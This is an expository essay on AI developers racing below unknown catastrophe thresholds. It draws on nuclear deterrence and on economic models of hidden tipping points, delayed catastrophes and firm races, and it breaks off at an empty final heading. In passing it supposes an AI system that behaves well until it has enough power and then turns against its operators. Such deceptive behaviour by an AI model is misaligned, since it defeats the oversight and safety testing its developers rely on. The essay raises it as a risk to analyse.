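# Uncertain catastrophe thresholds and unnoticed crossings in AI competition

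## Competition below a catastrophic line, and how the line could be missed

Some rivals compete in an activity that could ruin all of them at once. Nuclear-armed states are the standard case, and many researchers now describe the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the governments behind them, in similar terms. A catastrophic threshold is a level of capability, accumulated harm or provocation beyond which a catastrophe follows or becomes much more likely. Rivals who know where such a threshold lies have a reason to stay below it, and may then feel free to compete as hard as they like up to that point. Under threshold uncertainty, they do not know where it lies, so they could cross it without noticing at the time.

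### The shared-downside argument

The comforting argument, made most famously about nuclear war, is that actors who would all suffer from a disaster will try to avoid it. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), the political scientist Robert Jervis started from the fact that the major powers had not fought each other since 1945. He pointed to three properties of an all-out nuclear war: the devastation would be enormous, neither side would escape it, and it could come within days or even hours. Leaders who know that overreaching makes total destruction more likely have good reason to hold back.

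At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh read the exchange as a sign that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states should likewise prefer slow, cooperative development of artificial superintelligence, because the dangers of a race would fall on them as well.

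The prospect of a shared disaster restrains an actor only if its restraint changes the odds of disaster, either because rivals would respond in kind or because its own next step is the dangerous one. Suppose lab A expects lab B to deploy a dangerous system next month. If A holds back, it loses the prize and still suffers whatever disaster B causes. Because A suffers that disaster either way, its size doesn't affect A's choice. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) bases its argument on this point. UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, reports a similar result from three economists, who found that firms may keep racing even when the expected value of reaching human-level AI has turned negative. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a partial version of the same problem, since each lab bears only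 part of the hazard that its own speed adds.

### The stability-instability paradox

Where fear of a shared catastrophe does restrain rivals, it may also make them freer to fight or compete at lower levels, a claim known as the stability-instability paradox. In 1954 the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart suggested that the hydrogen bomb made limited war more likely by making full-scale war less likely. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder gave the idea its best-known form in a 1965 essay, and Jervis restated it in 1984. Both argued that a more stable nuclear balance makes the balance at lower levels of violence less stable. Snyder reasoned that if neither side can disarm the other with a first strike, and both know it, they "will be less inhibited about initiating conventional war".

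Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, explains the mechanism behind Snyder's version. Each side can absorb a nuclear strike and still destroy the other, so using strategic nuclear weapons first is suicide, and a threat to use them in response to a conventional invasion is not believable. The side with the stronger army can then attack as if nuclear weapons did not exist. Western planners feared this in Europe during the Cold War because they believed the Soviet bloc had stronger conventional forces.

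The usual modern example is the 1999 war between India and Pakistan. A year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani forces crossed the de facto border in Kashmir, and the two sides fought for about eight weeks in the mountains around Kargil. India did not strike back across the border. An Indian government review later concluded that a major conventional war might still be possible after the nuclear tests, but "only up to a given threshold", and that Pakistan had exploited that margin. In *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, Krepon treats this conclusion as a partial admission that the paradox applied.

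The paradox has a mixed record as a prediction. The Soviet Union never invaded Western Europe, and Kurita notes that scholars still dispute why. Pakistan, too, was fighting low-intensity conflicts with India long before it had nuclear weapons. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, goes further and argues that Snyder's logic gets South Asia backwards, because it was the danger of nuclear escalation that allowed the fighting. If escalation had been unlikely, India could have answered with its larger army, and Pakistan, the weaker side, would have had strong reason not to attack. Pakistani boldness and Indian restraint make sense only if both sides thought that a full-scale war might turn nuclear. Hiim and Tunsjø (2025), in *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox*, nevertheless find the paradox useful for understanding the present rivalry between the United States and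 China. They judge that the two countries are more likely to fight a limited conventional war in the seas off East Asia, which might escalate to a limited nuclear one, than the Cold War rivals were to fight on land in Europe.

Snyder and Kapur describe two ways a feared disaster can encourage competition that stops short of it. A rival may push because it feels safe, or because it expects the other side to be more frightened. Both could occur among AI developers.

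### From nuclear rivals to AI developers

Applied to AI, this reasoning predicts that competitors will hold back from the few things everyone counts as catastrophic, such as releasing a system that its makers know they cannot control, and compete hard over the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes states that seek to preserve their relative power at a time when AI may supply both economic competitiveness and military dominance. Companies compete for markets and investors. Under these pressures, a developer could sincerely fear the worst outcome and still train its next model as fast as it can, because it believes that model is not yet the dangerous one.

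According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a specific weapon. A more important difference here is that a nuclear state can fight a border war without launching its missiles, whereas in AI the competitive act and the catastrophic act may be the same. Fudenberg and Koh locate the danger in developing the technology, whether or not anybody uses it, and development also brings in the profits. Every competitive step would then move closer to the catastrophic line, wherever it is.

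So the arrangement works only if the actors know where to stop. Not knowing might make them more careful, and the Cold War offers some support for this. The United States stationed troops and short-range nuclear weapons in Europe partly as a trip wire, so that Soviet leaders could not count on keeping an invasion conventional. Thomas Schelling, a founder of deterrence theory, called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and Jervis credits it with much of the caution the superpowers showed in crises. But the strategist Richard Betts, whom Krepon quotes, pointed out that uncertainty also "widens the range for miscalculation". Jervis cites a historical finding that bears directly on which effect is stronger: with very few exceptions, states that challenged deterrence believed they could calculate the risks and avoid the unacceptable ones.

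Given that finding, rivals who know they are uncertain where the line is may well slow down. The danger comes from rivals who are confident but wrong about where it is, and competition rewards them for believing it is far away. One cautious actor may not help much. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models rivals who face an unknown threshold and finds that the most reckless of them determines which levels of activity can last.

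### Three kinds of ignorance

"Nobody knows where the line is" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

An actor, like somebody crossing a minefield, may not know where the line is but would know at once if they crossed it. Most economic models of an unknown threshold work like this. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster arrives as soon as the most advanced firm crosses the threshold, so until that happens, everyone knows the threshold is still ahead. Actors face ordinary threshold uncertainty if they can assign probabilities to the threshold's possible locations, and ambiguity if they have no probabilities to calculate with.

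An actor may instead know where the line is but not its own position. A company might decide that a model crosses the line if it can guide a novice through making a deadly pathogen. It would still need a test that shows whether its newest model can do this. If the test is poor, the company could cross the line without noticing, however precisely the line is defined. It would benefit from better tests, but not from more research on where danger begins.

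Developers may also not know how long after a crossing its consequences will appear. Suppose a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and anyone can copy them. The harmful use might come a week later or three years later. Until then, the developer sees no harm, which looks like evidence that the release was safe and encourages the next one. Unlike in a minefield, where a misstep has immediate consequences, survival doesn't prove that the line is still ahead.

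### Three routes to an unnoticed crossing

The most direct way to miss the line is to underestimate what a model can do. Fudenberg and Koh give two examples of a hidden technological threshold: AI that becomes able to improve itself rapidly, and AI that lets malicious people build a synthetic pathogen. In either case the developer learns about the ability by testing, but testers find only what they manage to draw out of a model, and someone with more time or a better method may later draw out more. A developer could therefore report in good faith that a model is below the line when it is above it.

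Harms can also add up to a catastrophe without any single event crossing the line. For example, many companies might deploy systems that each make it slightly harder to tell genuine evidence from fabricated evidence, until courts and elections can no longer function on shared facts. Each company could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that private actors have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, which may leave nobody tracking the total. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the probabilities of separate dangers also accumulate, even if the harms themselves never combine. Five independent risks of 3 percent each create about a 14 percent chance that at least one occurs, but a developer who examines them one at a time may find each tolerable.

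The remaining way to miss the line is to misjudge how a rival will react. *Against racing to AGI* observes that if states believe advanced AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, they have an incentive to go to war to stop an adversary from getting it. A government might see its own crash programme as ordinary industrial policy while its rival sees a last chance to act. The threshold then depends partly on what the rival believes, so a government could not find it by testing its own technology. Kapur similarly treats the probability of nuclear escalation as a function of decision-makers' perceptions, which can change over time. The standard historical example is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that some Soviet officials may have thought was cover for an attack.

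### A sharp line or a rising slope

All of this assumes there is a line. Risk might instead rise smoothly with capability, without any point that separates safe from unsafe.

For some purposes the difference disappears. Let *F(x)* be the probability that a hidden threshold lies at or below capability level *x*, and *f(x)* the corresponding density. If disaster has not struck by level *x*, and would have struck at once on crossing, the risk per unit of further progress is

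*λ(x) = f(x) / (1 − F(x))*.

The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time or progress, that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The first unit of progress carries a 1 percent risk. If no catastrophe has happened by level 50, the threshold must lie in the remaining half of the range, so the next unit carries a 2 percent risk. At level 90, the risk is 10 percent. A firm considering one more step faces the same odds whether it thinks of the danger as a fixed threshold at an unknown level or as a risk that rises with progress. Fudenberg and Koh use this equivalence and note that a constant hazard rate corresponds to an exponentially distributed threshold, in which case surviving so far gives no information about how close the threshold is.

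If the danger lies in crossing a hidden line, stopping short of it ends the danger, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model the risk does vanish once all firms have stopped. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the risk instead depends on how far capabilities exceed the level that current safety research can handle, so firms that pause remain exposed until safety catches up. Two firms that are level with each other both pause if they are not too far above the safe level, and both race if they are further above it. Misjudging their position would therefore be harmful even if there were no hidden line. Firms that believed they were closer to safety than they were could move beyond the range where self-interest supports a pause, and discover this only when neither wanted to stop.

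If risk rises smoothly instead of jumping at a threshold, the remaining worry is that its level is unknown. Surprisingly little can be learned about that level from a long period without a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 2 percent each year, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is about 82 percent. If the annual chance is 0.1 percent, it is 99 percent. A decade without a catastrophe therefore does little to distinguish a risk that most people would find intolerable from one twenty times smaller. Rivals also have no natural point at which to agree to stop, since each can ask for one more small step.

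### What the different kinds of evidence can show

The evidence has to be indirect, because researchers cannot let rivals cross catastrophic thresholds repeatedly and count how often they notice. Formal models show what follows from assumed incentives and beliefs, but not whether executives or ministers have them. Laboratory experiments come closer to real behaviour, and because the experimenter chooses the threshold, they can isolate the effect of hiding it. However, participants risk only some money at the end of a session and seldom represent a company or a country. Crisis simulations add those roles and rivalries, but the participants know that no missiles will be fired.

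Nuclear history provides evidence about real leaders facing real stakes, sometimes with archives from both sides. It can show that governments misread each other and that warnings failed. It is much weaker evidence of how close any episode came to war, because every known near miss ended without one, and historians have to argue about what would have happened if events had gone differently.

The record of AI systems up to December 2026 is the most direct evidence of how well developers notice what their models can do and have done. Its incidents fell well short of catastrophe, so they provide almost no evidence about where a catastrophic threshold lies. The record also contains only mistakes that somebody eventually found, so it would not include a crossing that nobody has yet recognised.

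## Deciding when a catastrophe may already have been triggered

A single planner who gets all the benefits of an activity and suffers all the harm has no rival to race, but still has to decide how far to go without knowing what level would trigger a catastrophe. Environmental economists have worked on this problem for about fifty years, with greenhouse gases, fisheries and epidemics in mind. Their models differ mainly in what the planner can conclude from the fact that nothing has gone wrong yet.

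### Two older models

In the hazard-rate model, a catastrophe can strike at any time, with a chance per year that depends on the current level of the activity. If *h(Q)* is that chance at level *Q*, the probability of getting through *t* years is

*p(t) = exp(−∫ h(Q(s)) ds)*, integrating from 0 to *t*.

Lowering the level can delay the catastrophe or make it less severe. The planner learns nothing from surviving, though, because in the model they know *h* from the start and past levels play no role.

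The unknown-threshold model goes back to the economist Murray Kemp, who in 1976 studied how to eat a cake of unknown size. Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel applied it to natural resources in 1994. In their model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's, the catastrophe strikes at the moment of crossing, so survival proves that every level tried so far is safe. Tsur and Zemel found that for a range of levels, the best policy is to stay at the current level. Going higher isn't worth the risk, and going back gains nothing because the current level is known to be safe.

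The two models can give the same odds of catastrophe for one more step up, but they differ once the planner stops, because the danger never ends in the hazard-rate model. In *Bio-economic resource management under threats of environmental catastrophes*, Tsur and Zemel stress that good management depends on which kind of uncertainty the planner faces.

Neither model suits a danger that takes time to appear. The Greenland ice sheet may have passed the point of irreversible melting in the 1970s, or it may not reach that point for decades, and nobody can tell which by looking at the ice today. Liski and Salanié (2026) built a model for such cases in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*.

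### The legacy of the past

Liski and Salanié compare their planner to a skater on thin ice. The ice cracks at some distance from the shore but breaks only later, and a skater who turns back in the meantime will come to less harm if it breaks near the shore. In their model, passing the threshold triggers the catastrophe, which arrives after a random delay. The planner observes only the arrival, unlike a skater who hears the crack.

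The legacy of the past is the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe that has not yet shown itself. To calculate it, let *M* be the highest level the planner has ever reached and *F(M)* the original probability that the threshold lies below *M*. Let *P* be the original probability that some past step triggered a catastrophe that is still on its way. Then

*legacy = P / (P + 1 − F(M))*.

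The denominator is the probability of having seen no catastrophe so far. Liski and Salanié assume an exponentially distributed delay, so a triggered catastrophe that has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each year.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, the mean delay is five years, and the planner jumps from 0 to 20 today. Imagine 100 worlds, one for each possible position of the threshold. The jump triggers a catastrophe in 20 of them, so the legacy starts at 20 percent. After five years, the catastrophe is still pending in about 7.4 of those 20 worlds and has happened in the rest. The other 80 worlds are safe. A planner who has seen no catastrophe by then is in one of the remaining 87.4 worlds, so the legacy has fallen to 7.4 / 87.4, or about 8.4 percent.

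The planner now jumps again, to 40. This triggers a catastrophe in 20 of the 80 safe worlds. A catastrophe is then pending in 27.4 of the 87.4 worlds, so the legacy rises to about 31 percent.

| Moment | Highest level tried | Chance of getting this far without a catastrophe | Legacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the first jump | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| Five quiet years later | 20 | 87% | 8.4% |
| Just after the second jump | 40 | 87% | 31% |
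| Five more quiet years later | 40 | 70% | 14% |

If the planner had made the second jump after one year instead of five, the legacy would have been about 38 percent, and after ten years about 27 percent. No amount of waiting would have brought it below 25 percent, because the second jump carries that much risk by itself, and the planner can learn only whether the first jump was safe by waiting.

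The same equations show what happens under steady progress. If each unit of progress carries a constant hazard *λ*, and the planner advances *v* units a year, the legacy of a planner who keeps surviving settles at

*λ × v × mean delay*,

as long as that product is below one. With a hazard of 1 percent per unit and a mean delay of five years, progress at 4 units a year leads to a legacy of 20 percent, and 8 units a year to 40 percent. At 20 units a year or more, the legacy climbs towards certainty, even though the planner has still seen nothing go wrong. Faster progress leaves less time for evidence about each step to arrive before the next one, so a clean record from a fast-moving field is worth less than the same record from a slow one.

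### Fatalism or caution

A high legacy can be a reason to slow down or to go faster. Liski and Salanié show that this depends on which of two levels is higher. *QE* is the level at which the planner would stop climbing if it were certain that no past step had triggered a catastrophe. *QD* is the level the planner would aim for if it were certain that a catastrophe was on its way.

Let *g(Q)* be the lasting net gain from going slightly higher, leaving catastrophes aside, and *D(Q)* the damage if a catastrophe arrives while the level is *Q*. *D′(Q)* is the rate at which that damage grows with the level. The two levels solve

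*g(QE) = k × λ(QE) × D(QE)* and *g(QD) = k × D′(QD)*.

At *QE* the planner weighs the gain against the chance of triggering the whole damage, whereas at *QD* the damage will happen anyway, so only the extra harm from being at a higher level counts. The factor *k* reflects the lower weight the planner gives to later harm. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, *k* is about 0.87 for a mean delay of five years and 0.4 for fifty. Long delays therefore make even a well-informed planner more willing to take risks.

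If the damage is much the same whatever the level at the time, *QD* lies above *QE*. A planner who starts from a low level then climbs without ever turning back and stops somewhere between the two. At the stopping point the planner weights the two conditions by the legacy *π*:

*g(Q) = k × [(1 − π) × λ(Q) × D(Q) + π × D′(Q)]*.

The higher the legacy, the closer the planner goes to *QD*. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism. If the disaster is probably coming and retreat would barely soften it, the planner may as well take the benefits while they last. In their simulated epidemic, a planner who gives priority to the economy lets infections rise to 50 with no legacy, and to 110 when a breakdown of the health system is certain. In their carbon budget model, the best plan above a critical legacy is to keep emitting without limit, which is certain to trigger the catastrophe if past emissions have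 not.

If the damage grows steeply with the level, *QD* lies below *QE*, and a high legacy makes the planner more cautious. The planner cuts the activity immediately so that the level is lower if the catastrophe arrives. If it doesn't arrive, the legacy fades and the planner raises the activity again, either to *QE* or, if it had already exceeded *QE*, to the highest level tried. In the epidemic simulation, a planner who puts more weight on lives starts with a complete lockdown, which lasts longer when the legacy is higher. Infections later return to their starting level. In this case, the legacy changes the path but not the final level.

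Liski and Salanié suggest that this difference in beliefs could explain why Sweden had looser Covid-19 rules than Finland and Norway. Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, argued that the virus was essentially uncontainable, which fits a high legacy and a fatalist response. But Liski and Salanié did not measure what any of the three governments believed, so the comparison only illustrates the mechanism.

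For AI, whether pulling back still helps after the trigger would depend on what the trigger was. If it was the release of model weights that can guide people through making a pathogen, the developer can do little to limit the damage by withdrawing its own service once others hold copies. The fatalist case fits this example better. If the trigger was the deployment of a system that will eventually act against its operators, the damage depends on how many power stations, laboratories and armed forces rely on the system by that time, and cutting back early could prevent much of that damage. Anyone arguing that it is too late for restraint therefore has to show both that the legacy is high and that retreat would save little, because a high legacy alone could equally justify an immediate pause.

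### Why survival can make a planner more careful

Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, study a similar problem in which each action adds to a stock that can only grow. Passing a hidden tipping point raises the yearly chance of catastrophe from zero to a fixed rate, permanently and without any signal. A catastrophe ends all further benefits. Restraint achieves nothing after the tipping point, so it only makes sense while the tipping point may still lie ahead. A planner who knew it had been passed would take the action with the highest immediate payoff.

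This produces what they call the pseudo-learning effect. Each year without a catastrophe makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead and that there is still something to protect, so the planner acts more carefully. The learning is "pseudo" because the planner's only evidence is the absence of a catastrophe, not a direct signal.

In one numerical example, the tipping point is at 0 with 90 percent probability and otherwise at 10. The planner starts with an action of about 1.85, because the catastrophe has probably already been triggered, whereas a planner who knew that the tipping point was at 10 would start at about 0.59. If the tipping point were at 0, a catastrophe would probably come quickly, so after about five units of time without one, the probability that the tipping point is there has fallen to about 6 percent. From then on, the uncertain planner acts more cautiously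 than the informed one until the stock reaches 10.

In this example, the planner can conclude from survival only that it has probably not crossed the line yet. The line is still no further away than 10, the only other place it could be. Companies and governments may well conclude from survival instead that the line must be far away.

When the tipping point could lie anywhere in a range, Guillouet and Martimort find that a planner whose stock has passed through almost the whole range becomes fatalistic. It is nearly sure that it has already crossed the tipping point, so it stops holding back. They also describe two planners with the same present stock, whom an observer who sees only that stock cannot tell apart. One acted heavily early on and then almost stopped, so its long survival is strong evidence that it has not passed the tipping point. The other built up most of its stock recently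 and has learned almost nothing about whether it has passed the tipping point.

### Decisions without the full record

The people running an institution change, and newcomers may not know how their predecessors reached the present level. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, models a chain of decision-makers who see the current stock but not whether a predecessor departed from the expected path. In the model, these decision-makers are too cautious. If successors could see an unexpected push, they would think it more likely that the tipping point had been passed and would act more boldly. That prospect would give the current decision-maker an extra reason to push, which is absent when the record is hidden. The caution sustains itself because low past actions make a crossing seem unlikely, which justifies keeping actions low.

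The 2024 version ended by reporting simulations which suggested that acting without the record did not significantly reduce welfare, because the paths with and without it differed mainly at early dates. But Guillouet and Martimort did not publish these simulations and offered them only on request.

The February 2026 version drops both the analysis of hidden actions and the claim about welfare. Guillouet and Martimort still describe the consequences for welfare as "minor" on the paper's web page, in an abstract that no longer matches the paper.

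A companion paper, *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its decision-makers also see only the current stock, but each takes office with the same fixed belief about the tipping point and ignores the evidence from past survival. They tend to act too boldly early on, and Guillouet and Martimort call leaving decisions to them "costly", without estimating the size of the loss. This newer result is compatible with the older one because the two rest on different assumptions about what newcomers believe. Together they show that losing the record can push decisions in either direction, and nobody has published evidence that the resulting loss is small.

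### The case for early caps

A society could deal with biased decision-makers by limiting what they may do at the start. In an earlier paper, *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, Martimort and Guillouet treat the precautionary principle as a cap on actions that nobody can adjust for a fixed period. They find such a cap optimal when an early crossing is unlikely, because decision-makers would otherwise raise their actions too quickly.

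In the companion paper, the planner's policy depends on the direction of the decision-makers' bias. Let *q* be the planner's initial probability that the tipping point has already been crossed, and *p* the decision-makers' probability. If *p* is higher than *q*, the decision-makers are too pessimistic. They think they have less left to protect than the planner thinks they do, so the planner gains by capping their early actions. A cap slows the growth of the stock, which leaves more time to learn from survival whether the tipping point has been crossed. If *p* is lower than *q*, they are too optimistic that they haven't crossed it and hold back too much, and the same formula can justify a minimum level of activity.

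In this model, the people who most need a cap are therefore those who believe it is already too late, because the model assumes that restraint after a crossing is useless. This is odd for anyone who thinks of the precautionary principle as a restraint on optimists. The comparison of *p* and *q* doesn't cover the separate problem of an optimist who thinks the threshold is much further away than it is.

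Guillouet and Martimort prove that a cap helps only for caps that apply very briefly at the very start, and only when the more distant of two possible tipping points is either near enough or far enough away. They expect simple early caps to be most useful where officials change often and disagree about the evidence, and less useful where an independent agency preserves knowledge between governments.

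### What would have to hold for AI

Liski and Salanié wrote about climate change and epidemics, and Guillouet and Martimort about the environment. Applying their results to AI would require a single measure of how far developers have gone, like the stock of carbon dioxide for the climate. But AI systems improve unevenly, and one that is weak at biology may be strong at breaking into computers. Progress might cross a catastrophe threshold in one field while an overall score barely changed.

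In both models, staying at a level also adds no new danger. The only remaining risk comes from steps already taken, and it fades with time. But an AI model of fixed ability could become more dangerous as more people use it or find better ways to use it. The remaining risk would then not fade at the expected rate during a pause, and the hazard-rate model would describe part of the danger better.

The worked example assumes that the mean delay is known, but the problem is harder if it isn't. Suppose the planner thinks that means of five and fifty years are equally likely. After the jump to 20 and five quiet years, the legacy is then about 14 percent instead of 8.4 percent, because the quiet could reflect a long delay. The models also assume that the delay doesn't depend on what the planner does next. If a hostile system waited until it had more power, further progress would bring the disaster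 closer, and the system's good behaviour until then would be poor evidence of safety.

In both models, the planner gets no warning before the disaster. AI developers can test their systems and study small incidents, and they could learn more from this than from the fact that no disaster has happened yet. Experiments can test how groups use early warnings about a threshold.

The legacy also depends on initial beliefs about the threshold. If the threshold in the example lay between 0 and 50 instead of 0 and 100, the legacy after the first jump and five quiet years would be about 20 percent. Climate scientists can base their estimates on physics and the history of past climates, but AI developers have no record of earlier AI catastrophes to estimate from. They may therefore face ambiguity, with no agreed probabilities to put into the formula.

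Finally, the planner has to know the highest level anyone has tried, and when. A regulator who saw only released models would miss those that companies had built and used only internally, so a legacy calculated from the public record could be far too low. With several developers, each would need to know the others' dates as well as its own.

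## Rivals who do not know where the line is

A planner with no rival stops when one more step would add more danger than benefit. Two rivals facing the same danger may go much further because each wants to be ahead. In some models, fear of a shared catastrophe still stops the race at a definite point, while in others it has no effect. The outcome depends mainly on what each rival can see of the other and what it expects the other to do.

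### Where two firms stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance their technology at the same steady speed until they decide to stop, and a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm's profit rises with its own level of technology and falls with its rival's. A catastrophe would end both firms' profits for good. The model represents the hidden threshold with a hazard rate, *λ(x)*, which both firms know and which depends only on the level *x* of the more advanced firm.

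Consider a firm that assumes its rival will go no further. One more small step raises all its future profits by some percentage, but it also risks losing all of them. The size of those profits therefore drops out of the comparison, and so does the rate at which the firm discounts the future. Let *a(x)* be the proportional gain in profit per unit of the firm's own progress. The firm continues while

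*a(x) > λ(x)*.

This rule assumes that the rival stands still, which is false while both firms are racing. Fudenberg and Koh nevertheless prove that neither firm goes past the rule's stopping level, where *a(x)* equals *λ(x)*, provided that each sees at once when the other stops. Once both reach that level, a firm left alone would stop, because going further is no longer worth the risk. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. At lower levels this reasoning fails, because a rival left alone would carry on and take the lead.

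There is also a floor, the level where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the starting point. Every equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no firm gains by changing its strategy alone, ends between the floor and the ceiling. A higher known hazard lowers both. The ceiling rises when profits depend more on being ahead.

### A worked race

In an example with invented numbers, each step a firm takes raises the logarithm of its profit by 0.12, each step its rival takes lowers that logarithm by 0.10, and the hazard at level *x* is 0.01*x*. The chance of a catastrophe on the way to level *x* is then *1 − exp(−0.005x²)*.

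If the firms could agree on a common stopping point, they would stop at level 2, because each gains only 0.02 when both take a step. When they compete, each firm counts the full 0.12 it gains from its own step, so they stop at level 12. The floor and the ceiling are the same here because a firm gains as much from its own progress wherever its rival stands.

| | Level where they stop | Chance of catastrophe on the way | Rise in each firm's profit if they survive |
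|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that agree on a common stop | 2 | 2% | 4% |
| Competing firms that know the hazard | 12 | 51% | 27% |
| Competing firms that think the hazard is half its true size | 24 | 94% | 62% |

The competing firms accept roughly even odds of losing everything for a 27 percent rise in profit. Neither would accept that trade if offered it all at once. At level 11, each firm sees a 12 percent gain for an 11 percent risk, but its rival takes the same step and cancels most of the gain.

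The last row goes beyond Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the firms know the hazard. Firms that underestimate the hazard by half would estimate a 76 percent chance of a catastrophe by level 24, and would still go to that level because they weigh each step separately.

The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. If the hazard persists at the highest level reached, Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm continues while

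*a(x) > λ′(x) / (r + λ(x))*,

where *λ′(x)* is the rate at which the hazard grows and *r* is the discount rate. Only the growth of the hazard now counts against going on, since the firm bears the existing hazard whether it stops or not. In the worked race with a discount rate of 10 percent, the right-hand side starts at 0.10 and falls, so a firm that gains 0.12 per step never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect, and it resembles the fatalism of a planner who thinks that the catastrophe is already on its way.

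### Slow news and distrust

A firm that stops unseen falls behind while its rival races on, and it remains exposed to the hazard that its rival creates. Fudenberg and Koh study this with a constant hazard *λ* that is higher than the gain *a* from a firm's own progress, so that firms with perfect information would stop at once. If *b* is the proportional loss from a rival's progress, racing forever becomes an equilibrium when the average delay before a firm learns of its rival's stop exceeds

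*(λ − a + b) / (r × a)*.

In the illustration, the hazard *λ* is 1, *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.25 and *r* is 0.1, so the critical delay is 15 units of time. A race with that hazard would end in catastrophe after one unit on average, so news would have to be very slow to exceed the critical delay. With a hazard of 0.6, the critical delay would be 7 units. When news travels quickly enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but each firm wants the other to stop first, and they may go somewhat past the ceiling while they wait.

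Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh add the small complication that either firm might be of an irrational type that never stops. Suppose news of a stop takes two units of time on average to arrive, with the other numbers as in their illustration. If each firm thinks its rival is less than about 9 percent likely to be rational, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe, even when both firms are rational. From 9 to 17 percent, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, racing becomes increasingly unlikely. If each firm thinks the other is 50 percent likely to be rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4 percent.

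The required trust is only nine percent because the hazard is extreme. With a hazard of 0.6, the same formulas give 38 percent. Firms that underestimate the danger therefore need more trust in each other before they will stop, and they stop later when they do.

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can even make a race harder to prevent. Firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster news helps a firm that stops first, because it spends less time as the only one that has stopped. But it also tempts a firm to ignore the agreed date and keep racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped. In the original illustration, with trust at about 8 percent, stopping together works if the news takes longer than about 2.3 units to arrive on average, and stopping first works if it takes less than about 0.6. In the narrow range between these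 delays, nothing prevents the race, so a modest improvement in monitoring can undo an agreement to stop together that would otherwise have worked.

News of a rival's capability affects a race differently from news that the rival has stopped. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race to use a dangerous military technology in which states trade safety against performance. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because extra risk is unlikely to change who wins, while states that learn they are nearly level have more reason to cut corners. A transparency agreement that revealed that the two sides were nearly level could therefore increase the danger unless it also let each side verify the other's restraint.

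### Keeping pace with safety

A firm can also slow down without stopping for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the same two economists let each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. There is no hazard up to the level of capability that safety research can handle, and that level rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing at speed *g*.

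What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the edge of safety worth as much as it is under the actual, rising one. The paper compares it with two cutoffs:

*(1 − g) × (a − b)* and *(1 − g) × a*.

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by *(1 − g) × (a − b)*. When the hazard is lower than this, racing is better even for the two firms jointly. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up profit growth of *(1 − g) × a*, so racing is the best reply to a rival that always races, unless the hazard exceeds this higher cutoff.

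If the gains and losses match those in the worked race and safety advances at half of full speed, the cutoffs for the effective hazard are 1 percent and 6 percent. Below 1 percent, pacing cannot last in any equilibrium where the firms respond only to their current positions. Between 1 and 6 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations. Above 6 percent, pacing is still an equilibrium, but permanent racing is not. Faster safety research makes pacing easier by lowering both cutoffs, but racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at nearly full speed.

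Cooperation between firms need not be safe, either. In part of the middle range, the paper's model has an equilibrium in which the firms take turns at risky development and both earn more than they would by pacing. A catastrophe matters to these firms only because it would end their profits.

Secrecy narrows the conditions for pacing. The last part of the paper assumes that a firm's newest system stays hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm can then race unseen, build a lead, and keep it after its rival finds out and starts racing too. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the delay; above the higher one, it can survive any delay; and between them, there is usually a maximum delay it can survive.

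With the same numbers, a discount rate of 5 percent and a constant hazard of 3 percent whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, pacing survives a delay of up to about 10.5 units of time, where one unit is the time a racing firm needs for one step. If the hazard is 2 percent, the limit is 5 units. So if firms believe the danger is a third smaller, pacing can survive only about half as much secrecy. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track their unreleased systems. This matters for the 2026 proposals to pace AI development, because a promise that covered only released models would not limit a firm's hidden lead.

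### Why a shared catastrophe might deter nobody

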